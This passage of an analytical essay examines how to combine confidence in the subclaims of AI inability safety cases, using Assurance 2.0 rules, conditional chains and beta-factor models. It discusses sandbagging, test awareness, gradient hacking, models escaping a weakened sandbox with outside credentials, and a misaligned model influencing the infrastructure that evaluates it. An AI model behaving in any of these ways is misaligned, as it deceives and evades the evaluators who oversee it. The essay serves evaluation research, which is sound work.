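So far the confidence in each subclaim has stayed fixed while the dependence changed. In practice, the same oversight can distort both. An expert judging whether the proxy tasks are valid usually assumes that the developer has the right attacker in mind, and another expert may assume the same when judging elicitation. Each expert's confidence is then conditional on the absence of a shared cause of failure, the wrong choice of attacker, even if nobody wrote that condition down.

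Suppose the shared cause of failure is a wrong picture of the attacker, and the chance of this error is 20%. If the picture is right, each subclaim holds with probability 0.9, and if it is wrong, each holds with probability 0.3. The subclaims are otherwise independent. The experts all report 0.9 because they had in mind the case where the picture is right.

| Calculation | Joint confidence |
|---|---|
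| Multiply the reported confidences: 0.9⁴ | 0.656 |
| Allow for both situations: 0.8 × 0.9⁴ + 0.2 × 0.3⁴ | 0.527 |
| Correct each confidence, then multiply: 0.78⁴ | 0.370 |

The corrected confidence in each subclaim is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.78. The true joint confidence of 0.527 is lower than the developer claimed but higher than the corrected confidences would give if the subclaims were independent. The probabilities are invented, but the three results fall in the same order for any cause that makes every subclaim less likely to be true, if nothing else connects the subclaims.

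The result of 0.656 is too optimistic, as a critic who points to the subclaims' shared cause would say, but the overestimate comes from the 0.9s rather than from multiplying them. Correcting the 0.9s lowers the product to 0.370, and accounting for the dependence raises the figure to 0.527.

The example also shows that the Fréchet bounds, which allow for any dependence between the subclaims, can't correct confidences that were too high to start with. Four confidences of 0.9 gave a floor of 0.6, but the true figure is lower. With each confidence corrected to 0.78, the floor falls to 0.12 and the ceiling to 0.78.

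Stating the condition as a sideclaim solves most of the problem. The developer would claim 80% confidence that its picture of the attacker is right and, if it is, 90% confidence in each of the four subclaims. Confidence in the whole argument would then be 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or 0.525, which leaves out only the tiny chance that all four subclaims hold even if that picture is wrong. But the developer must count the condition only once. If four experts each reduced their own 0.9 by a fifth to allow for the same risk, the product would be 0.72⁴, or 0.27, because the same doubt would be counted four times.

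*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a similar oversight in safety research done by AI agents. Ten papers might each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming, or secretly working against its developers, and together look very reassuring. But some may have excluded "gradient hacking", in which a model manipulates its own training, from their scope. If the new agent learns to do it, those papers fail together, and anyone who treated them as independent evidence will have been overconfident. The dependence itself also lowers confidence, because the papers serve as backups for each other in supporting the same claim.

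Reviewers can look for hidden conditions by changing an assumption and seeing how much confidence in the conclusion changes. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) varies one assumption in a worked safety argument from full belief to total disbelief, and confidence in the top claim falls accordingly. In the attacker example, raising the chance of a wrong picture from 20% to 50% lowers joint confidence from 0.527 to 0.332. A developer that can't say whether the chance is nearer 20% or 50% has little reason to debate whether proxy validity should be 0.90 or 0.92.

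### What happened when researchers tried the arithmetic

Barrett and colleagues applied two of these rules to a fragment of the cyber template. The fragment belongs to the branch on novel attacks, where the developer relies on monitoring after release. Its claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it:

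- Incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting one.
- The model goes offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false.

They assigned the three subclaims illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, given the evidence for each. Each subclaim also had a sideclaim about its evidence, and another sideclaim covered the whole step, making seven components. Multiplying the seven confidences gave an overall confidence of 0.2, or 0.17 in a later, more precise calculation. The sum-of-doubts method gave an overall confidence of zero, because the seven doubts add up to more than one.

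Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% overall confidence. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs about 99.3% under either rule. They expected that level to be very hard to reach for any claim in the fragment, let alone across a full safety case with many more components.

The two rules agree at this level because small independent doubts rarely overlap, so the product is almost as low as the floor. But 99.3% isn't a general requirement, because 95% confidence in each component would be enough if the seven doubts always coincided. The permissible doubt about each component ranges from 0.7% to 5%, depending on how much the doubts overlap, which neither rule measures. The uncertainty is greater for the original values, for which the Fréchet bounds allow confidence in the whole argument to be anywhere from zero to 0.6, the lowest of the seven confidences.

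Barrett and colleagues recognised that the subclaims might not be independent, because monitoring, revision and shutdown could all rely on the same budget, people and research insights. They also observed that revising the safety case quickly could leave more time to take the model offline. Time saved at one stage can therefore offset a delay at another. For example, if detection takes two days instead of one but revision takes three instead of five, the developer still meets the seven-day limit even though the subclaim about detection is false. However, an overstretched team could lose time at every stage at once.

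The shared team could therefore make 0.17 too low or too high. It is too low if the confidences already allow for a weak team, because the failures would then tend to happen together. It may well be too high if whoever set the confidences assumed a competent and well-funded team, or if the developer was relying on spare time at one stage to make up for delays at another.

The lower bound from the sum of doubts does not require the subclaims to be mutually independent, although the paper says it does. The total doubt equals the sum when no two subclaims can fail together, and is smaller when failures overlap. Li states the same bound for arbitrary events. A shared budget therefore invalidates the product of the confidences, but the bound still holds if the confidences already take the budget into account.

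### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their rules

Both rules come from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases developed by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI. Their manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), multiplied confidences when the subclaims were independent and together strictly implied the parent claim. When the subclaims did not strictly imply the parent claim, it offered the sum of doubts, which it described as sound but often highly conservative. Their later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), no longer recommends either rule for general use, though it still accepts both in some circumstances.

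They object that both rules produce figures that fall with every layer of the argument and depend little on its content. For example, a developer might have 90% confidence that its proxy tasks are valid. If it splits this subclaim into one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them, with 90% confidence in each, the product falls to 81%, even though the developer knows no less about the model than before. The two new subclaims are probably either both true or both false, but multiplying the confidence levels treats them as independent.

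Bloomfield and Rushby now ask why a step in the argument has several subclaims and choose a formula to suit the reason. The subclaims may address different hazards, address the same concern in different ways, or build on one another. Their summary compares seven formulas for three subclaims with confidences c₁ = 0.9, c₂ = 0.85 and c₃ = 0.8. The corresponding doubts are d₁, d₂ and d₃.

| Rule | Formula | Result | Intended use |
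|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if negative | 0.55 | Any dependence |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 | Independent subclaims, all needed |
| Containment | the largest confidence | 0.9 | One subclaim removes every concern that the others remove |
| Diversity | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 | Independent support for the same claim |
| Arithmetic mean | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) ÷ 3 | 0.85 | Separate parts of the risk, equally weighted |
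| Weighted average | 0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.2c₃ | 0.865 | Separate parts of the risk, unequally weighted |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × (c₂ given c₁) × (c₃ given c₁ and c₂) | 0.761 | Subclaims that build on one another |

For the averages, each confidence refers only to its own part of the risk. The chain uses conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95.

The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, so the remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%. The choice of formula affects the result far more here than a change of a few points in the confidence in any subclaim.

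Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest using confidence in the argument to calculate expected risk. This is the risk if the argument is right, multiplied by confidence in it, plus the risk if the argument is wrong, multiplied by one minus that confidence. If the risk is 100 times as high when the argument is wrong, lowering joint confidence from 0.656 to 0.527, as in the attacker example, raises expected risk by more than a third. An overlooked shared cause could therefore change a decision to release a model.

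Bloomfield and Rushby applied the new approach to the fragment that Barrett and colleagues had studied. The subclaims form a chain because the developer has to detect an attack before it can revise the safety case, and has to revise the case before it withdraws the model. With their own sideclaims included, the three subclaims have confidences of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56. If the second and third figures are already conditional on success at the earlier stages, the chain rule multiplies all three to give about 0.218. (The 0.17 is lower because it also includes the sideclaim for the whole step.) The product rule uses the same arithmetic, but Bloomfield and Rushby now regard the result as exact instead of an approximation that relies on independence.

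The product is exact only if the people who supplied the figures estimated the second subclaim's probability on the assumption that the first was true. The wording supports this reading, since the second subclaim refers to revision within five days "of" a detected attack. But Barrett and colleagues chose the figures to illustrate a method that assumes independence. An assessor who knew that monitoring had worked would probably think better of the team responsible and raise the confidence in revision above 0.81.

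In the March 2026 revision, Bloomfield and Rushby still present probability as an additional tool. They still judge a safety case mainly by whether its logic is sound and whether it survives determined attempts to find fault with it.

### Which formula fits the four subclaims?

An average is the wrong way to combine confidence in the four subclaims, because they don't cover separate parts of the risk. If the proxy tasks are worthless, the score is worthless for every threat, however good the elicitation was. A developer that was certain of three subclaims and had no confidence in the fourth would still get an average of 0.75. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, who reviewed many such methods for NASA, similarly objected that the total can hide one very weak subclaim among 20.

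Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would have rejected such an argument earlier, when checking its logic. That defence is weaker for an AI model. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they say justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works and its hazards, and nobody understands a frontier model that well. If all four subclaims remain seriously uncertain, the formula itself has to account for a weak subclaim.

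Averages may still be useful within threat-model coverage. A developer could average its confidence across the listed threats, weighting each by its share of the total risk. It would then need a sideclaim that the list is complete, which is Bloomfield and Rushby's own example of a sideclaim in an argument that proceeds hazard by hazard.

Containment and diversity don't fit either, because both assume one true subclaim can support the conclusion by itself. Valid proxy tasks can't make up for an attack that nobody thought to test. The containment rule is especially easy to misuse because Bloomfield and Rushby label it "total dependence", which sounds right for subclaims with a common cause. The rule takes the largest subclaim confidence, 0.9 in their example, but when an argument needs every subclaim, total dependence can give at most the smallest, 0.8.

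The conditional chain fits best because the subclaims build on one another. The developer can start with threat-model coverage, then estimate how likely the proxy tasks are to be valid if the list of threats is right, and then how likely it is that elicitation was adequate if both of those hold. The margin needs two estimates, one assuming elicitation was adequate and one assuming it was not, because the margin may be wide enough even if elicitation was inadequate.

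Suppose the answers for the first three subclaims are 0.9, 0.92 and 0.9, and the margin has a 97% chance of being wide enough if elicitation was adequate. Overall confidence is then:

0.9 × 0.92 × (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × m)

Here *m* is the chance that the margin is wide enough when elicitation fell short. If the developer based its margin on gains that other teams achieved, *m* might be 0.8, and the result is 0.79. If the margin depends on what the developer's own testers thought they had missed, *m* might be 0.1, and the result is 0.73. A single confidence for "sufficient margin" would hide this difference. It is therefore most useful for a reviewer to ask how wide the margin would look to someone who already knew that the elicitation had been poor.

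Any shared cause that the experts took for granted should go before the chain as a sideclaim and be counted once. When the dependencies are too complex for a chain, Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian network.

The chain does not need the subclaims to be independent, but experts must judge how confident they are in each subclaim given that the earlier ones hold, which is harder than judging each one separately. Li proves that a product of conditional guarantees is valid but does not verify such guarantees for the security system, even with thousands of labelled examples from it. Developers of AI models have no comparable record of inability arguments that turned out to be right or wrong.

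A developer that can't defend its conditional figures can use the Fréchet bounds instead, provided its confidence in each subclaim already accounts for shared causes. To guarantee 95% joint confidence under any dependence, it would need 98.75% confidence in each of the four subclaims. Few developers could justify that for a model near a threshold.

The chain rule gives the same joint probability whichever subclaim comes first, so a reviewer can use it to check whether an expert's estimates are consistent. Suppose an expert has 90% confidence that the proxies are valid and 95% confidence that elicitation is adequate if they are. Joint confidence in the two is then 85.5%. If the same expert has 90% confidence in adequate elicitation without assuming valid proxies, then confidence in the proxies given adequate elicitation must be 95%. An expert who answers 85% instead has contradicted the earlier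 figures, possibly by assuming something in one answer but not the other, and the reviewer can ask what it was.

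## What goes wrong when one test result supports several subclaims?

Every figure in the conditional chain needs evidence, and developers often take that evidence from the same few tests. This can be reasonable, because one result can answer more than one question. A man who weighs himself once can record his weight in both his training diary and a medical form, but he would be wrong to treat the two entries as separate weighings that agreed. If he weighs himself ten times on a scale that reads three kilos light, the readings will agree and all be wrong.

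Developers can legitimately use one low score as evidence against several threats, and Bloomfield and Rushby allow one claim to support more than one step of an argument. The mistake is to count that score twice, as if it were two results, or to run several tests with the same elicitation methods and treat the results as independent.

### Two explanations for a low score

Before any testing, a reviewer has 70% confidence that a model is incapable of some dangerous task and 80% confidence that the testers' elicitation is adequate, and considers the two independent. The score will be low if the model is incapable or the elicitation is inadequate. Of 100 equally likely scenarios, only 24 give a high score:

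| | Elicitation adequate | Elicitation inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Model incapable | 56 (low score) | 14 (low score) |
| Model capable | 24 (high score) | 6 (low score) |

The score is low, which rules out those 24 scenarios and leaves 76. The model is incapable in 70 of the 76, so confidence in incapability rises from 0.70 to 0.92. Elicitation is adequate in 56 of the 76, so confidence in adequate elicitation falls from 0.80 to 0.74. The low score supports the first subclaim but counts against the second, because poor elicitation is one cause of low scores.

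A low score reduces confidence in adequate elicitation much more when the reviewer expected the model to do well. If the reviewer's confidence that the model is incapable starts at 0.3 instead of 0.7, a low score raises it to 0.68 but cuts confidence in adequate elicitation from 0.80 to 0.55. This matters more as models improve, because a low score from a strong model is surprising and gives the reviewer more reason to doubt the measurement.

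OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models are a mild example. They scored slightly worse than before on one group of biology tests, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the lower scores prompted thezvi to worry about sandbagging, though mostly because of a general concern about it. A slight drop could easily be noise, but it is at least as much a reason to check the tests as to be reassured.

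Combining the two subclaims into one statement can hide the problem. The low score raises confidence in the combined statement, that the model is incapable and the elicitation was adequate, from 0.56 to 0.74. So it seems to support "thorough testing found no dangerous capability", even though it makes the thoroughness of the testing more doubtful. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point with playing cards. Learning that a card is an ace makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but no more likely to be red. They therefore want evidence for each part of a combined claim.

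### Counting a score or a method twice

In the example, an incapable model always scores low and a capable one scores low 20% of the time. A low score is therefore five times as likely from an incapable model, which raises the odds of incapability from 7:3 to 35:3, a probability of 0.92. If the safety case reports the score in two chapters and a reviewer counts it as two results, the odds become 175:3, a probability of 0.98. The reviewer's estimate of the chance that the model is capable then falls from 8% to less than 2% without any new information.

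Suppose the testers run a second test of the same capability with the same elicitation methods. If those methods failed to bring out the capability the first time, they will fail again. A low first score therefore guarantees a low second score, and confidence should stay at 0.92. Treating the scores as independent produces a larger error with each added test. After ten low scores, a reviewer who did this would put the chance that the model is capable at about one in 23 million, when it is still about one in 13.

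The figure of 0.98 would be correct if the second test's elicitation failed independently of the first's. If the tests share some elicitation methods, the correct figure lies between 0.98 and the figure for fully shared methods. For example, if the second effort has a 60% chance of failing when the first has failed, two low scores justify a figure of 0.95. This example leaves out scoring errors in the old test set, which a new one can expose. But a new test set can't show what the model could do with an elicitation technique that the testers never tried.

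Expert opinion can involve the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues polled 50 simulated experts, all instances of GPT-4o-mini with assigned roles, to estimate how likely various objections to the cyber template were to hold. Ten runs gave similar answers, with standard deviations of four to seven percentage points. The procedure is therefore repeatable, but copies of one model may well share its errors.

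### Confirmation measures

High confidence in a claim after a test doesn't show that the test was informative, because confidence may have been high already. Assurance 2.0 therefore includes confirmation measures, which estimate how much a piece of evidence supports a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several, including one due to Keynes and another that Good and Turing developed while breaking codes in the Second World War. For a claim C and evidence E:

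Keynes = log [P(C given E) ÷ P(C)]

Good = log [P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not-C)]

Keynes's measure compares confidence after the evidence with confidence before it. Good's asks how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In both, a positive value means support, zero means irrelevance and a negative value means that the evidence counts against the claim. With base-10 logarithms, the low score gives:

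| | Model incapable | Elicitation adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before and after | 0.70, then 0.92 | 0.80, then 0.74 |
| Keynes | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Good | +0.70 | −0.15 |

Bloomfield and Rushby call a Keynes value of 0.26, for an expert who goes from neutral to confident, "rather lukewarm". By that standard 0.12 is weak, but the Keynes measure has a ceiling, and from a starting probability of 0.70 even certainty would give only 0.15. Good's measure has no ceiling, so it is more useful for comparing tests.

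To use Good's measure, the developer must also estimate how likely a low score would be if the model were capable. In the example, this probability is 20%, the chance that elicitation was inadequate. If that chance were 5%, a low score would be 20 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one, compared with only twice as likely if it were 50%. The strength of a low score as evidence therefore depends on how good the elicitation was.

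Bloomfield and Rushby found a similar weakness in a worked example about software testing, using probabilities that they admit are invented. On their assumptions, passing the tests raises confidence that a program is correct only from 98.5% to 99.5%. A faulty program would pass 33% of the time, largely because the method of deciding what counts as a pass is unreliable. If the assessors first establish that the specification is suitable for testing, that figure falls to 13% without any more tests. A pass is then more than seven times as likely for a correct program as for a faulty one, up from about three times.

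A related formula measures what a second piece of evidence adds to the first:

P(C given E₁ and E₂) ÷ P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂ given E₁)

The second result adds most when it is likely if the claim is true but unlikely given only the first result. With the same elicitation, a second low score was certain in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and confidence doesn't change. With independent elicitation, a second low score had a 94% chance given only the first, so the ratio is about 1.07 and confidence rises from 0.92 to 0.98.

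Barrett and colleagues applied this idea to detecting new cyberattacks, where a developer might monitor both criminal chat groups and reports from companies' security centres. The second source is useful to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. They also found two practical difficulties. Experts have to supply the probabilities, and Assurance 2.0 has no threshold for how much weight is enough.

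### Separate evidence for adequate elicitation

The example suggests looking for a result that depends on the quality of the elicitation but not on whether the model has the dangerous capability. Testers could try to recover a capability they know is there, perhaps because another team trained the model to hide it. They could also show that further effort brings diminishing gains, or a second team could attempt the same tasks with its own methods.

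The table shows how each kind of evidence changes the probabilities in the example. In this example, adequate methods recover a known capability 90% of the time, and inadequate ones 30% of the time. Gains level off 95% of the time with adequate methods and 60% of the time with inadequate ones. The 60% figure is high because testers who don't know about a technique often reach a plateau too. The second team has a 20% chance of inadequate elicitation, independent of the first team's. All these figures are invented.

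| Evidence after the first low score | Model incapable | First team's elicitation adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Another low score with the same elicitation | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| The testers recover a known capability | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gains level off | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| A second team also gets a low score | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Recovering a known capability gives the most support to the subclaim that elicitation was adequate. This check is hard to pass, as the misclassified models in the sandbagging audit showed, but a planted capability may be easier to recover than a natural one.

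Scores that level off are useful evidence only if they rose first. If a model scores zero on a dangerous task after one day of work and still scores zero after 30, the model may be incapable, or the testers may never have found the right approach. The later result is the same low score, obtained with more effort. Testers would learn more from a similar task that the model can partly do, where better methods would visibly raise the score.

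The second team's low score strongly supports the claim that the model is incapable, but it does little to support the claim that the first team's elicitation was adequate. The probability of that claim remains just under its original 0.80. An incapable model scores low whoever tests it, so the agreement doesn't show that the first team did well. However, the argument needs only one adequate attempt, and there is a 94% chance that at least one of the two teams made one. A high score from the second team would have shown that the model was capable and that the first team had missed something.

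### Tests in the Mythos 5.2 system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 has a good example of one exercise supporting several conclusions. Teams of experts used the model on research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. The passages that thezvi quotes contain four kinds of finding:

| Finding | Conclusion it bears on |
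|---|---|
| 13 of 16 bacteriophage participants and 14 of 16 rare-earth participants called the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | The model gives experts substantial help |
| No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | The model falls short of CB-2 |
| The model cited literature of little relevance and overestimated how novel small variations were | The model's scientific judgement is weak |
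| Teams had significant operational problems, which Anthropic linked to product surfaces and tool use | Some difficulties may not reflect the model's capability |

One exercise can legitimately support the first three conclusions, because each has its own measurement or observation. But these conclusions aren't independent. Faulty tools would probably have lowered the feasibility scores and also reduced the help participants got from the model.

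The fourth finding weakens the second because it casts doubt on whether elicitation was adequate. The model would probably get a low feasibility score either if it lacked the ability or if the tools got in its way. If the reported problems raised a reviewer's estimate of the chance that elicitation was inadequate from 20% to 40%, the low score in the running example would raise confidence that the model is incapable from 0.70 to only 0.85, instead of 0.92.

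Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the operational problems. But the passages thezvi quotes include no estimate of how much better the reports would have been with working tools. Such an estimate would help a reviewer separate the two explanations. Thezvi doubts that this method would give warning before someone finds a way around the models' weaknesses.

The result of another test in the same release has three possible explanations. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

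The low rate could mean that the model is better behaved, unable to escape or aware that it is being tested. The older models' results make inability unlikely and show that the test can detect the behaviour. Test awareness is harder to dismiss, since the 5.2 models expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, internal transcripts, outside testing and studies of the model's internals, some of which could distinguish good behaviour from test awareness, particularly if the transcripts come from ordinary work.

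### Reuse in other system cards

Anthropic reused test runs more directly for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging or refusals. This second use is legitimate because a transcript contains information that the score leaves out. How strongly a clean transcript counts as evidence against sandbagging depends on how often a sandbagging model would reveal itself in writing. Thezvi thinks a model could stop doing so just when it mattered most.

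A forum critique of the same card, *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated a critical analysis*, points out a circular form of reuse. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the infrastructure that measures its capabilities, but said it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. The critique objects that the tool used to look for the problem might be causing it. The objection holds to the extent that Anthropic's evidence came from the affected infrastructure. If a compromised system would have produced the same clean result, that result has zero value on Good's measure.

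The critique also mentions that one experimental scaffold produced a 427-fold speedup. This is evidence of capability, but it also raises the question of how well the same scaffold would have done on the other tests.

Developers also reuse results from one card to the next. For example, Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5.5 by comparing it with Mythos 5.1, and its summary of that decision doesn't discuss whether elicitation was adequate for either model. In July, Anthropic had similarly compared Opus 5 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Each comparison may be sound, but the same verdict in several cards doesn't amount to separate confirmations.

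OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology evaluations by the threshold they inform, High or Critical, which makes part of this tracing easier. Developers could also list the subclaims that each result supports or weakens, including the subclaim that elicitation was adequate.

### Does modelling everything jointly make reuse harmless?

A statistician could reply that reusing a test result is harmless if a single model covers all the subclaims and the evidence. The 100 scenarios are a small model of this kind. The low score rules out 24 of them, and ruling out the same 24 again changes nothing. Any number of subclaims can then be assessed against the remaining 76.

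The reply is correct, but the model has to include anything that could make several results wrong at once. If it treats the quality of elicitation as independent across tests when the testers used the same methods throughout, ten low scores will again reduce the doubt to one in 23 million. The developer also has to use the model to calculate the confidence that subclaims are true together. Multiplying the updated figures for incapability and adequate elicitation gives 0.92 × 0.74, or 0.68, but both are true in 56 of the 76 remaining scenarios, or 0.74.

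A joint model can still count evidence twice if the experts already know the test results. Suppose an expert has seen the low score and therefore reports 92% confidence that the AI is incapable. If the developer starts from this figure and then updates on the low score, the confidence rises to 98%, with the score counted twice even though it appears only once in the joint model. Developers can avoid this by recording the experts' estimates before testing begins.

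When that is no longer possible, a reviewer can ask how confident the expert would have been in the elicitation if the score had been high. In the example, the expert would have been 100% confident, because only adequate elicitation of a capable model produces a high score. Real tests are less conclusive, but a high score should still leave the expert more confident than a low one. An expert who gives 80% in both cases has not yet taken the score into account.

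## Can the beta-factor model of common-cause failure be applied to subclaims?

The conditional chain needs a separate judgement about dependence at almost every step, and developers rarely have evidence for even one. Reliability engineers had a similar shortage of evidence about pumps and valves, and many settled for a single number, the beta factor. It is the fraction of a component's failures due to a cause that also makes the other components fail. The same arithmetic applies to subclaims, and a usable beta factor would let a reviewer allow for dependence with one estimate. But engineers estimate the beta factor from records of many similar components failing, and inability arguments have no such records.

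### Why engineers needed a beta factor

Nuclear plants have spare pumps, valves and generators so that they can survive the loss of one. If the spares failed independently, a plant would almost never lose all of them at once, but real equipment fails together much more often than that. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 164 common-cause failures, 25 of them complete, in US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) records for 1997 to 2001. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) states that most of the recent safety studies had found that common-cause failures contributed significantly to the risk of core damage.

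Even if only a small fraction of failures are shared, they can account for most of the risk. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* analyzes an invented cooling system with three pumps and two generators. Each generator fails with probability 0.006, so if they were independent, both would fail about 36 times in a million. But 2% of generator failures are shared, which adds about 120 in a million. Those shared failures make up 72% of the whole system's failure probability.

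K. N. Fleming introduced the beta factor in 1975, and it is perhaps still the most common approach across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Fleming split a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers causes that affect only one component, and the second covers shared causes.

Take two standby pumps, either of which can cool the plant alone. Each develops a hidden fault about once in 50 years. Staff test both pumps once a year and repair any fault they find, so a fault lasts half a year on average. Each pump is therefore out of action 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. Rausand and Lundteigen give a formula for the average fraction of time for which both are out of action, where τ is the time between tests:

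[(1 − β)λτ]² ÷ 3 + βλτ ÷ 2

Here λτ is 0.02. If β is zero, both pumps are out of action at the same time for a little over an hour a year. If β is 0.1, the total is almost ten hours, and nearly nine of those come from the shared term.

A third identical pump would cut the one hour to about a minute if the pumps failed independently. With a β of 0.1, it would cut the ten hours only to about nine, because in Fleming's model a common cause always makes every component in the group fail.

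Later models allow for common causes that disable only some of the components. The multiple Greek letter model keeps β and adds γ, the chance that a cause that has disabled two components also disables a third. It adds further letters for larger groups. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a closely related method that sets this chance at 0.5. In the example with three pumps, that would cut the shared downtime from about 8.8 hours a year to 4.4.

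The alpha-factor model counts failure events instead of failed components. In a group of three pumps, α₁, α₂ and α₃ are the fractions of events in which exactly one, two or three pumps fail. As the IAEA explains, the model is practical because analysts don't need to know how often operators called on the pumps.

Both α₂ and β describe shared failures, but α₂ is a fraction of failure events, while β is a fraction of component failures. If a pair of pumps has 1,000 failure events and 11 of them involve both pumps, α₂ is 0.011. Those 11 events account for 22 of the 1,011 pump failures, so β is about 0.022.

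### Where engineers get their values

A plant's own records would be the best source of data, but the IAEA considers it highly unlikely that one plant has had enough multiple failures for an estimate. Analysts therefore pool events from many plants and judge which of them could have happened at their own. Estimation is getting harder because even the pooled data are shrinking. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause failures fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020.

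Analysts without suitable data can use a generic value of β. The IAEA suggests 0.1 for components that are unlikely to contribute much to the risk, and considers 0.2 a reasonable worst case. It discourages generic values where there is an alternative, because they don't show what could be done to protect a plant.

Engineers can also estimate β by scoring a system's design and operation. Humphreys proposed a checklist for this in 1987 with eight factors, including separation, similarity, procedures and training. An expert grades each factor from a to e, adds up the points for those grades and divides the total by 50,000. The resulting β ranges from 0.001, if every factor gets the best grade, to 0.30, if every factor gets the worst.

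Part 6 of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has a longer checklist. It has 37 yes-or-no questions, with 20 on physical design, 3 on analysis, 10 on human factors and 4 on the environment. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticisms that even designers find many of the questions ambiguous, that the scores seem arbitrary, and that one or two improvements may not change β at all.

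The values below come from these methods. The sources for the last two rows give an α₂, which the arithmetic for the pair of pumps converts to a β. The final row uses the average α₂ of 0.0205 cited in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026).

| Source | Applies to | β |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Components with little data | 0.1, with 0.2 as a worst case |
| Humphreys's checklist | Redundant equipment in general | 0.001 to 0.30 |
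| IEC 61508-6 checklist | Logic units | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| IEC 61508-6 checklist | Sensors, and final elements such as valves | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Ma and colleagues | Motor-driven pumps (α₂ of 0.0107) | About 0.02 |
| Wishart and colleagues | Average across components (α₂ of 0.0205) | About 0.04 |

The choice between models matters much less than the data. The IAEA cites two exercises, one European and one Scandinavian, in which analysts compared the models and found that the choice was unimportant if everyone used consistent data. A better formula would therefore not make a β for subclaims credible if no data supported it.

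### Applying the formula to subclaims

Suppose an argument needs *n* subclaims, each with doubt *d*. The reviewer divides that doubt into two parts. With probability βd, a shared cause makes every subclaim false, and with probability (1 − β)d, something specific to one subclaim makes that subclaim false. The argument holds only if the shared cause and all *n* separate causes are absent:

joint confidence = (1 − βd) × (1 − (1 − β)d)ⁿ

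If two subclaims back each other up, the argument is in trouble only when both are false. That happens if the shared cause is present, or if it is absent and both separate causes are present:

joint doubt = βd + (1 − βd) × ((1 − β)d)²

With a doubt of 0.1 about each subclaim, the results are:

| β | Joint confidence when the argument needs all four subclaims | Joint doubt when two subclaims back each other up |
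|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.656 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.018 |
| 0.2 | 0.702 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 0.774 | 0.052 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

Like dependence in general, the same β raises confidence in a chain of necessary subclaims and lowers confidence in a pair meant to back each other up. When β is 0.1, a generic value used in engineering, confidence in the chain rises by only about two percentage points, while the backup pair becomes almost twice as likely to fail.

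A cautious reviewer should therefore choose a low β for subclaims that form a chain and a high β for subclaims that back each other up. The IAEA similarly warns that common-cause failures tend to be "non-conservative" for valves in series, all of which have to open. This is mostly a minor issue for plant designers, because they usually worry about backups. In an inability argument, the chain is the main structure, so a high β would make the argument look better.

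Even a β of zero isn't the most pessimistic assumption for a chain of subclaims, because the beta-factor model can't represent subclaims that compete for one testing budget. No value of β lowers joint confidence to the Fréchet floor of 0.6.

The formula also slightly understates the total doubt about each subclaim, a flaw that O'Connor and Mosleh point out for components. It treats the shared and separate causes as independent, so both can be present at once. At a β of 0.5, the total doubt is 0.0975 instead of 0.1. Raising the separate doubts to bring the total back to 0.1 lowers the chain's joint confidence from 0.774 to 0.765. This correction is too small to matter to a reviewer who can't tell whether β is 0.1 or 0.5.

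### Which subclaims share the cause?

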